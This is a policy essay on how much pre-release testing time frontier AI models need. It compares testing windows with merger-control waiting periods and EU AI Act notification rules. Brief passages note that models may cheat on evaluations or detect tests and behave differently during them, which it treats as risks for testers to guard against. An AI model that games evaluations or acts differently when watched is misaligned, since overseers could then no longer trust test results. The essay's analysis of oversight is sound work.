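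The effect of extra work varies by subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra work helps most when a model can check its own progress, for instance by running code. Models can do this in cyber attacks, which are a main reason governments want early access.

Haste can also lead testers to overstate a model's ability, if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score or miss the model's cheating. Checking for either takes time. Models may also detect a test and behave differently during it, a problem that extra days alone would not solve.

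### The shortest useful window

Testing takes less time than the sum of these steps because testers can do some of them in parallel. Automated questions and expert attacks can run at the same time, but a human study that begins only if the expert results are worrying must wait for those results. The testing stage therefore lasts as long as its longest sequence of tests that depend on one another.

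Let *a* be the time for set-up, as before, *L* the length of that chain, *q* the time for analysis, reporting and the developer's reply, and *f* the time for fixes and retesting. The shortest useful window, counted from notification to release, is

*W* = *a* + *L* + *q* + *f*.

If the notice period is shorter than *W*, the developer has to delay the launch or someone has to skip a step. Fixes and retesting come last, so they are the most likely to be skipped.

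The table applies the rule to a minor update of a familiar model and to a major new model, with all figures in working days. Figures marked "illustrative" are assumptions to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Minor update | Major new model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and security | 0 | 3 | Illustrative |
| Connection | 1 | 2 | Illustrative |
| Automated question sets | 3 | 3 | AISI's "few days", taken as three |
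| Long agent tasks | 4 | 8 | Illustrative |
| Expert attacks on safeguards | 2 | 10 | Minor: illustrative. Major: upper end of AISI's standard tier |
| Study with participants | None | 15 | AISI's "several weeks", taken as three |
| Analysis and report | 2 | 3 | Illustrative |
| Developer's reply | 1 | 2 | Illustrative |
| Fixes | 1 | 4 | Illustrative |
| Retest | 1 | 3 | Illustrative |

For the minor update, all three kinds of test can run at the same time, so *L* is the four days that the agent tasks take. The window is 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 working days.

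The major model takes much longer if testers follow AISI's plan and begin each tier only after seeing the results of the previous one. They spend 3 days on automated questions, then 10 on expert attacks while the agent tasks run in parallel, and then 15 on the human study. That makes *L* 28 days and the window 5 + 28 + 5 + 7 = 45 working days, or nine weeks. If they start everything on the first day, *L* falls to 15 days, the length of the human study, and the window falls to 32. This saves 13 days, but they may pay for a study that the earlier results would have shown to be unnecessary.

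Real evaluations give a rough check on these totals. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published dates with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, 17 weekdays later. In the example, testing everything at once and writing it up takes 18 weekdays. METR did not do the same mix of tests, so the close match is partly luck. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller step, METR went from first checkpoint to preliminary findings in nine weekdays, compared with six for the minor update in the table. The example may slightly underestimate the time needed for small releases.

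METR could evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max faster partly because it had already studied GPT-5. It judged the newer model a "low-risk incremental improvement", with no changes to its design or training that mattered for the risks in question. A tester needs good information from the developer to reach such a judgement. A company calling its own model a "minor update" is weak evidence, because a modest change in training can produce a large change in one dangerous skill.

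Set-up, reporting, fixes and retesting would take up 17 days of a 20-working-day notice period for the major model. Testers would have three days left, which is only enough time for the automated questions.

### The EU's 20 business days

The best-known published benchmark for an adequate evaluation is 20 working days. It comes from an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 Code of Practice that covers the most capable models. The appendix says evaluation teams will have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, it says "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

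The binding part of the Code's wording is that evaluation time must suit the risk, the method and the method's novelty. Some accounts make the wording sound stricter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) states at one point that the Code requires companies to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A signatory that allowed 12 days would need to explain why, but it could argue that 12 were enough for a familiar test.

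The guidance covers companies that have signed the voluntary Code and provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the obligations for such models would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The guidance applies first to the companies' own evaluation teams, and a separate appendix extends it to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must generally use. Signatories may skip the external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The 20-business-day public call mentioned in the second exception is time for finding evaluators, not for testing.

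The appendix does not give AISI a right to 20 days with a model, nor does it require the 20 days to come immediately before release or testers to spend them on the release candidate. The period runs from designing the tests to analysing the results, so it excludes the contract, the fixes and the retest. On the table's figures for a major model, those steps and the connection would add 12 days, for a total of 32.

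AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also says, as quoted by miclchen, that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the Code's figure, which covers "most" risks and methods, and it better fits the difference between minor and major releases. Neither passage explains the choice of 20 days, so their agreement may reflect a shared convention more than two separate measurements.

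The case against much shorter periods is stronger. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they rely on existing tools and have little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. This comparison assumes the same number of staff for each testing period, so a larger team might do better. Actual windows are often even shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

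Apollo's experience with a later Anthropic model shows what can happen when a test needs new methods. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic kept its launch date, and the public got no finding from Apollo.

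### Automated testing and standing access

Developers can reasonably argue that evaluations no longer need as much time. OpenAI made part of this argument in 2025, when it attributed its shorter tests to automation. AISI has also automated a good deal of its work. It released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, and later published a playbook of its engineering methods so that other testers need not build everything themselves. As models get better at writing code and reading transcripts, they will probably take over more of the design and analysis.

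Testers can also do more before they receive the model. AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report in advance, leaving only the final prompts and settings until it has access. This should make the remaining work faster and better, since reviewers are not checking the method in the last days before a launch.

The savings are largest for tests that testers already know how to run. AISI rated its light, automated tier as low in accuracy and confidence, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It did not know how often these tests would miss a danger that slower tests would find, which matters a great deal if testers cancel the slower tests after a good automated result. Better automation may also lead testers to run longer tasks, as the work on token budgets shows, which would use up some of the time saved. AISI is trying to forecast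 the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which could save time and money if the forecasts prove accurate for new models.

Standing access to earlier versions could save more time. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar enough to the final model. If testers finished the human study and most of the expert attacks on a checkpoint of the major model, the final window might fall from 32 working days to 18: 1 to connect to the release candidate, 5 to repeat the most important tests, 5 for the report and reply, and 7 for fixes and retesting. It could fall further if the early tests had exposed the main faults and the developer had fixed them.

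Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous access for evaluators working inside a developer, partly because capabilities change quickly. Their main concern is how companies use AI internally, which a test before launch may miss altogether. The first trials were much more limited. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. The team that spent six days at OpenAI could not query the model involved in the incident, and working on site does not save much time without access to the model.

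The value of early testing depends on how closely the early version resembles the final one. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can change a model substantially in the last 20 business days before release. They raise this as a drawback of long evaluation periods, but it is equally a problem for replacing a final check with early testing. AISI described the definition of "sufficiently similar" as an open scientific question. Differences are most likely to matter in safeguards, which developers often finish late.

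The counter-argument therefore supports a shorter final window for developers that give testers early and continuing access, and a short window for minor updates. It is much weaker for a major model that testers have never used. Early access moves much of the work earlier, so an authority that wants a short final window has to learn about the model well before the developer chooses a launch day.

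## How merger control uses notification and waiting periods

According to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, companies in the United States before 1976 often closed mergers before officials had properly examined them. Consumers bore the harm while the government fought the case, and courts often would not unwind a finished merger even when the government could show it was unlawful. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires the parties to most large deals to notify both agencies, which share merger review, and wait before closing.

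The EU has a similar system. The UK's general regime is voluntary, but Parliament has added two compulsory ones for particular kinds of deal.

### From first contact to clearance

An agreement to merge usually triggers the duty to notify if the deal is big enough. In the US, the basic size threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission adjusts it every year. Where notification is compulsory, the parties can't close the deal until they have filed and waited. Companies in a hurry therefore have their own reason to file early, and these regimes seldom set a filing deadline.

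In Britain and the EU, merging companies normally contact officials well before they formally file. They send a draft, officials ask for whatever is missing, and the companies revise it, sometimes several times. When the officials are satisfied, they declare the filing complete and the first waiting period begins.

Officials use that period mainly to work out which deals need a closer look. They read the companies' internal documents and ask customers and rivals what they expect to happen to prices. Most deals raise no concern and can go ahead. For the rest, the authority opens a longer inquiry and demands much more evidence. The companies may offer remedies, such as selling a factory to a competitor. At the end, the authority clears the deal, clears it on conditions, or tries to stop it.

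### Why the clock starts at a complete filing

Starting the waiting period only when a filing is complete means that a company with a poor filing delays its own merger without reducing the time officials have to review it. If a 30-day wait began with the first letter, a company could send a single page, take three weeks to answer questions about it, and leave officials nine days for the review. The disadvantage of requiring a complete filing is that officials who are short of time can keep delaying the start by saying that something else is missing.

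The time a company actually waits is therefore longer than the period in the statute. Let *p* be the time spent on pre-notification talks, *v* the time officials take to check that the filing is complete, *S* the statutory waiting period, and *h* the days on which the clock is stopped. The total is

*D* = *p* + *v* + *S* + *h*.

The law nearly always limits *S*. It often leaves the other three open.

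Pre-notification can take longer than the statutory first phase of a merger review. In the UK, the first phase is 40 working days. Pre-notification averaged 34 working days in the year to March 2016, 71 in 2024/25 and 57 in 2025/26, according to slides on the Law Society website. For EU deals, Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, estimate that pre-notification takes perhaps a week or two in simple cases and many months in complex ones.

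The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has tried to limit this time without a change in the law. The CMA's *Mergers charter one year on* (2026) gives its targets as 40 working days for pre-notification and 25 for clearing a straightforward case once the statutory clock has started. The first cases under these targets averaged 39 and 24 working days. At those averages, a straightforward deal would take 63 working days, or more than twelve weeks, compared with five weeks for the second target alone.

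Pre-notification is useful because officials learn a great deal from the drafts, but it makes the statutory time limit a poor guide to when a company will get its decision.

### The American, European and British general regimes

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, buyer and seller both file and then wait 30 calendar days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If the agencies take no action, the parties may close when the period ends. Before then, an agency can issue a "second request" for documents and data. Both parties must then substantially comply and wait another 30 days. The Act sets no deadline for complying, so the second waiting period starts only when the companies are ready. If the agency still objects, it usually has to persuade a court to block the deal. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* found that significant US merger investigations averaged 12.3 months from announcement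 to conclusion in 2025.

The agencies can also end the first 30 days early, but companies cannot count on it. In fiscal year 2019 the agencies granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests for early termination. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). During those four years, nearly every harmless deal had to wait the full 30 days, although the limit itself stayed the same. The agencies granted five of 1,345 requests in fiscal 2022 and 265 of 911 in fiscal 2025.

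The agencies and businesses have also fought over what a complete filing must contain. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form so that they could screen deals effectively within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. While the appeal continues, companies may use the old form, which is almost 50 years old and which the agencies consider inadequate for modern mergers. The waiting period is still the same length, but officials now have less information when it begins.

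The EU Merger Regulation also requires companies to suspend a deal until the European Commission clears it, according to the law firm Sidley. The first phase lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. If the Commission has "serious doubts" about the deal, it opens a second phase, which lasts 90 working days, extendable to 125. Companies file a shorter form for simple cases. The 25-day limit still applies, but the Commission sometimes clears these deals early, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). If the Commission misses a deadline, the law treats the deal as cleared.

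The Commission can suspend its review deadline when companies have not provided required information. LexisNexis reported that the Commission suspended the second-phase deadline in its review of MMG's purchase of Anglo American's Brazilian nickel business. Companies cannot close the deal during a suspension, so they have a strong reason to provide the missing information.

Britain's general regime, by contrast, is "voluntary and non-suspensory", in the words of DWF's *DMCC Act* (2025), so companies need not notify a merger and may close it without waiting. If they do notify, the CMA has 40 working days for its first phase, according to the CMA's *Merger notice template*. A second phase normally takes 24 weeks, which the CMA can extend by eight. Companies often notify anyway, because the CMA can investigate a deal for up to four months after it closes and becomes public, and can order the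 buyer to sell what it bought. The CMA can also order the companies to keep their businesses separate during an inquiry.

Voluntary notification spares companies the paperwork for thousands of harmless deals, but the CMA has to search for mergers that nobody reports, and it finds some of them late. About 15% of the first-phase cases in Linklaters' *CMA Merger Outcomes* (2024), which covers January 2024 to October 2025, concerned deals that had already closed. The government confirmed reforms to the regime in May 2026, but the legislation has yet to follow. Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* describes changes to the CMA's jurisdiction, its decision-making panels and the time for agreeing remedies.

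### Ten working days for designated digital firms

Parliament made an exception to the voluntary system for the largest technology companies. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, which roughly means it has entrenched market power there. The CMA designated Apple and Google in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update*. A designated firm, and every other company in its group, must report certain deals before they take place.

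The duty applies when the group's stake in another company reaches 15%, or passes 25% or 50%, and the group has paid at least £25 million for its shares in total. Forming a joint venture can trigger it too. The target must have a link to the UK, but it can be based anywhere as long as it supplies goods or services to someone in the UK. The CMA's *Guidance on the mergers reporting requirements for SMS firms* (2024) adds that free services count and that the deal need not relate to the activity for which the CMA designated the firm.

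The firm sends a report, which the CMA expects to be about five pages long, according to its *SMS merger reporting notice*. The CMA then has five working days to decide whether the report is sufficient. It cannot reject a report that is in the right form and contains everything on its published list. That list may include only what the CMA needs to decide whether to investigate or freeze the deal. These limits make it hard for officials to gain time by asking for more information.

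After the CMA accepts the report, the firm must wait another five working days, so a sufficient report delays a deal by at most ten working days. This rule, in Part 1 (Digital Markets) of the Act, has been in force since 1 January 2025. The CMA can consent to earlier completion and can revoke that consent until the deal completes.

The ten-working-day wait only has to give the CMA time to decide whether to open an ordinary merger inquiry and, if so, whether to order the companies to hold off while it investigates. If the CMA does neither, the firm may complete the merger. Ten working days would be too short to investigate a large merger.

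A firm must judge for itself when to report a deal. It must report before it becomes unconditionally obliged to go through with the deal, which is when the Act treats the deal as taking place. But the CMA does not want reports on hypothetical deals, because it could waste time on one that collapses or changes. A deal should be "sufficiently advanced and likely to proceed" before the firm reports it. If the deal later changes materially, the firm must report again. Under the CMA's guidance, a change in the size of the stake or an added board seat is material, but a movement in exchange rates is not.

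Ministers can change both five-day periods by regulations, after consulting the CMA. Parliament could therefore start with a short waiting period and would not have to pass another Act if it proved too short.

### Approval under the National Security and Investment Act

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is much stricter. It covers purchases of companies that do sensitive work in 17 areas of the economy, including defence, energy and AI. The buyer must notify the government and get approval before completing the deal, as the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* explains. The Act applies to buying an AI company, not to releasing a model. Ministers plan to narrow the AI category and widen the one for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

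Officials first check the notice and can reject it if it is in the wrong form or has too little information for them to decide whether to look further. Once they tell the buyer that they accept it, the government has 30 working days either to clear the deal or to "call it in" for a full assessment. An assessment lasts 30 working days, with 45 more if the government reasonably believes there is a security risk and needs the time. After that, the government and the buyer can agree further extensions. The assessment ends with clearance or with a final order that imposes conditions or prohibits the deal.

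Under the Act, the assessment clock stops when the government formally requires information or calls a witness. It restarts when officials confirm either that they have what they asked for or that the deadline for supplying it has passed. A company therefore cannot freeze the assessment indefinitely by refusing to answer, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Under an American second request, by contrast, the final 30 days do not begin until the companies have substantially complied.

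A deal that the buyer completes without approval is void, meaning it has no legal effect. This could hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a seller who has already spent the money or a bank that lent against the shares. The Act therefore lets anyone materially affected apply to have the deal validated afterwards. Even without an application, the government must validate the deal or call it in within six months of finding out about it.

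Companies can complete a merger under the American or EU rules if the authority has not acted by the deadline, but under the National Security and Investment Act the buyer still needs approval after the deadline passes. This prevents deals from going through because the government was late, but leaves companies more dependent on officials meeting their deadlines.

### Filings, clearances and time taken

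The table compares each regime's first stage and most recent annual figures. "Ended at the first stage" means the authority did not open a longer inquiry, except in the EU row, where the figure is first-phase clearances without conditions as a share of all approvals.

| Regime | First wait | Can the deal close during it? | Cases | Ended at the first stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Hart-Scott-Rodino | 30 days from complete filings | No | 2,006 reported, fiscal 2025 | 97.9% | FTC and DOJ |
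| EU Merger Regulation | 25 working days from a complete notification | No | 398 approved, 2024 | 98% | European Commission, Agence Europe's *European Commission reports on rigorous enforcement of its policy* |
| UK general regime | 40 working days from a complete notice | Yes, unless the CMA orders otherwise | 881 considered and 39 investigated, 2025 | 90% of those investigated | CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) |
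| UK designated digital firms | 5 working days from acceptance | No | No figure | No figure | None |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | 30 working days from acceptance | No | 1,324 notified, 2025/26 | 95.6% | Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) |

The British general figure looks lower because the CMA had already set aside more than 800 of the 881 mergers and formally investigated only the doubtful ones. In the year to March 2026 it concluded 32 first-phase inquiries and cleared 21 deals unconditionally, according to Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers*.

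Compulsory notice seems to bring in most of the mergers that regulators act against. The American agencies acted against 18 mergers in fiscal 2025, 16 of which companies had reported under the Act. The agencies might have heard of many of these anyway, since large mergers make the news, but the rules also kept the companies from completing the deals before the agencies could respond.

Officials tend to use all the time available when they have doubts about a deal. Under the National Security and Investment Act, they took an average of 29 of their 30 working days to call in a deal after accepting a compulsory notice. The CMA's averages of 39 and 24 working days were also within a day of its targets. It met the targets in every case it counted (it did not apply the pre-notification target in one case, and the companies opted out in two), so nearly all of the counted cases must have run close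 to the limit. A legal maximum is therefore a fairly good guide to how long a difficult case will take at that stage.

Stages without a fixed time limit can lengthen. The National Security and Investment Act requires officials to decide whether to accept a notice only "as soon as reasonably practicable". Goodwin gives the average time to acceptance as 11 working days in 2025/26. The year before, the medians were 7 for compulsory notices and 8 for voluntary ones, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026). A median and an average are not directly comparable, but A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* also reports that acceptance took longer as the number of notices rose. At 11 days for acceptance and 30 for the review, a buyer could wait 41 working days to learn whether the government will call in the deal.

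Reviews also take longer when the government requests information, because this pauses the statutory clock, and Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* notes that these requests have become more frequent. Deals that the government called in and then cleared took an average of 24 statutory working days but 47 calendar days. That is nearly two weeks longer than the 34 or so calendar days that 24 working days would take without pauses or public holidays. The nine final orders took an average of 69 statutory working days and 97 calendar days, which leaves almost no room for pauses, but nine cases are too few to explain why.

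### Penalties for closing early

A standstill deters companies only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain from closing early. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is small beside a deal worth billions. The agencies generally do not seek a penalty for a first, inadvertent failure to file if the company corrects it promptly and explains it. In fiscal 2025 they received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed.

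Maximum fines in the UK and EU rise with a company's turnover. In the UK, a designated digital firm that completes a deal without reporting it, or before the waiting period ends, risks a fine of up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover. The EU has the same maximum. Under the National Security and Investment Act, the maximum is 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and a person who completes a deal without approval can also go to prison for up to five years.

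Companies can break a standstill without formally closing a deal, which lawyers call gun jumping. In one American case, the oil company EP Energy agreed to a $1.4 billion takeover and let the buyer's side run significant parts of its daily business before it closed. The companies paid $5.6 million to settle, or 0.4% of the takeover price.

Merger control also has to guard against false or incomplete filings, because the waiting period starts based on what they contain. The home-care company Amedisys agreed to a $1.1 million penalty after the Justice Department accused it of falsely certifying that its answers were complete. The department is also suing the investment firm KKR, which it accuses of altering and withholding documents in its filings, and says the maximum penalty is more than $650 million. In Britain, the government can reopen a decision under the National Security and Investment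 Act if false information materially affected it.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Mergers and model releases are both hard to reverse. Merged companies close offices, combine their staff and learn each other's secrets, and a court order cannot undo all of that. An open-weight release is even harder to undo. A model on the developer's own servers is more like the completed mergers that the CMA investigates, because it can still be withdrawn, though late. Merger law's argument for a standstill is therefore strongest for open-weight releases.

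Two-stage review would also suit models, because testers have too few experts to examine every release in depth. Most mergers clear the first stage, but a larger share of models would probably need in-depth review. Merger thresholds select deals mostly by size, and most large deals do little harm to competition, although the American agencies issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, compared with 2.1% of deals overall. A law on frontier models would select them for being highly capable, which is what worries the testers.

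Officials can also screen a merger from documents alone, because the companies already have records of their sales, customers and plans. The CMA can decide from five pages whether to ask more questions. A developer's documents can describe the tests it has run, but outside testers have to use the model to find out what those tests missed. A filing about a model could hardly count as complete if the testers could not log in to it.

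The greatest difference is that a signed deal is more stable than a model before launch. The parties to a deal know when they have changed its price or terms, and the CMA can list the changes that require a new report. A developer can change a model until launch, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Restarting the waiting period after every change could delay release indefinitely, but never restarting it would let a developer notify one model and launch another. The merger rule that a material change requires a new report is still the right starting point, but it would need a test of materiality based on what the model can do, and evaluators have not yet agreed on one.

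Most companies make large acquisitions rarely, and they can spend the waiting period arranging finance or holding a shareholder vote. AI developers can release models more often. Anthropic launched models on 1 and 22 September 2026, 15 working days apart. A 30-working-day review of the first would have been half finished when the second was ready. Pre-notification talks averaging 57 working days for each model would not be feasible, though a regulator in constant contact with a few developers would not need to start from nothing each time.

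Internal use and limited previews before a model's general release closely resemble gun jumping in mergers. A standstill that covered only general release would not restrict them, just as a merger rule that covered only the transfer of shares would not have covered the conduct at EP Energy. Lawmakers would have to define which uses count as release.

Fines based on turnover would transfer easily to AI model releases, but the rule that unapproved deals are void would not. Parliament can make a purchase void because ownership exists only in law. It could also void a developer's contracts with its customers, but anyone who had already downloaded the model's weights could still run them.

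The duty on designated digital firms fits frontier AI best in one respect, because it applies to a short list of companies that the CMA has already identified. Apple and Google, for example, do not have to work out whether they are covered. But the CMA must complete a formal investigation before it designates a firm, and the Act allows nine months for that. A new AI company could train and release its first frontier model before the CMA decided whether to designate it.

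## What the EU AI Act requires developers to notify, and when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of very large AI models to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The amount of computation used in training triggers this duty, so developers must often notify the office before anyone knows how capable a model will be or when it will go on sale. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters.

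### The compute threshold and the two-week limit

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is classed as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also class a model this way, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

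A model cannot be tested before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can change this threshold or add other indicators without new legislation.

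The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has its figures ready on the first day would therefore find it hard to justify waiting until the fourteenth.

The duty to notify once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold matters more than the two-week limit, because developers nearly always know in advance. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, make this point. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

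In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate their total use of computing power before the main training run begins, because they plan and book it in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week limit applies from then. If it does not, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected use, during training and afterwards, in case the total exceeds the threshold.

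The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation. A developer could argue that it does not "know" a run will cross the threshold until the run is well under way, since runs fail and companies cancel them. That argument would be weak if the developer had already signed a contract for the chips.

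### A 90-day training run

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. The six comes from training, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token.

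Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A training run that uses 4 × 10²³ operations a day for 90 days totals 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 3.6 times the threshold. It crosses 10²⁵ on about day 25. Even a developer that learned of this only on that day would have to notify by about day 39, with about 51 days of the run left.

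In reality, the developer chose both numbers before training began. Suppose it settled the plan 30 days before training. On the Commission's reading, it must notify at least 16 days before the run starts. If post-training and testing take another 60 days after the run and the EU launch is on day 150, the Commission is notified at least 166 days before launch. Notification at the later deadline, day 39, would still come 111 days before launch. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 were short by comparison, though they were one of the longer periods an outside tester has reported. However, METR had a model to test, while the Commission would have only a notification.

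The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. About 11,600 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would complete the example in 90 days. A company has to reserve that many chips well ahead, so the Commission can plausibly say that developers know early.

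Besides the main training run, developers must count fine-tuning and the computing power they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model from which a smaller model learns. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, in which case the Commission would have to find it and designate it.

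A model can also reach the threshold shortly before release. A developer might plan to use 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, then decide a week before launch to add a final round of training that uses 6 × 10²³, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵. The two-week limit for notification would then end a week after launch. Article 52 also requires notification "without delay", which should bring it forward, but does not tie it to the release date. The Act therefore guarantees no minimum notice before release, although notice is usually long because frontier training takes a long time.

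### What the developer files

The notification can be very short, but it must show that the model meets the condition. Under the guidelines, this means giving the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10²⁵, and describing how the developer reached it. The estimate may be out by up to 30% in either direction. In this example, the true figure could be between about 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵, and the model would meet the condition anywhere in that range. For a model close to the threshold, the margin could affect whether the developer files before training or halfway through it.

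Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require developers to give a planned release date. Developers also don't have to describe what the model can do, unless they want to contest its classification.

A developer can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It can try to show that the model will fall short of the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of those results. The European Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model presents systemic risks. It cannot argue that safeguards will make a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards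 as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for removing the model from the category.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no time limit for any of these steps, and the developer's obligations continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially. A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

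An incomplete notification under Article 52 does not delay the company's plans as an incomplete merger notice would, because Article 52 imposes no waiting period. A developer that fails to notify still risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model without a notification.

One notification may also cover many launches. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. If a company spends a year building five products on one pre-trained model, each noticeably better than the last, it files under Article 52 once. The fifth might be far more dangerous than the first, and the AI Office could not tell from the original notification when it would be released.

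### The safety framework and the model report

Later documents from the Code of Practice fill some of these gaps. Most leading Western developers have signed this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta has not. Developers that haven't signed must explain their measures to the AI Office in some other way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information and access.

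The Code requires a safety and security framework, which sets out how a company assesses its models and decides whether their risks are acceptable. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. An established developer will already have a framework and may only need to update it.

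The framework describes a company's methods more than any one model, but it also includes a forecast. Signatories sort risks into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates, such as March to September, or a set of probabilities. This gives officials useful information that they can't get from the compute figure, but it doesn't tell them when the model will launch.

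The model report describes the model's capabilities and safeguards, the test results, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. Under the European Commission's text, companies must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market", so a company can deliver it on launch day. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late. In that case, the company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes to the wider risks.

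The table applies these rules to the example, with pre-training starting on day 0 and the EU launch on day 150. It assumes the developer notifies on the last permitted day and has no framework yet.

| Document | When it is due | Latest day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notification | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Day −16 |
| Safety framework | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before EU launch | Day 12 |
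| Copy of the framework for the AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | About day 19 |
| Model report | By EU launch | Day 150 |
| Model report, with permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report first | About day 171 |

The developer need not send the AI Office any further document of this kind about the model between about day 19 and launch, a period of more than four months. During that time, it finishes training, builds the safeguards and chooses a release date.

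Reports on older models may give some clues about a company's plans. A signatory generally has to update the reports for its most capable models on the market every six months, and each report must describe in broad terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The Code allows for these plans to change.

If a company deliberately changes a model after launch in a way that materially affects its risks, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of the update's confirmation, which could be after the release. The 15-day extension is also available for these updates.

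All the launch deadlines refer to the EU market, so a company that launches in the United States in May and in the EU in June owes its model report in June. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expected that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies finished their compliance work. Such a gap lets European officials watch how the model performs elsewhere, but people there may already be using it before the report arrives.

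### Whether release has to wait

Article 52 does not require a developer to delay a release after notifying the Commission. The Commission has no fixed period to review the notification, and the developer does not need an answer before it trains or launches the model. The AI Act has no equivalent to the EU merger rules that make companies wait for clearance.

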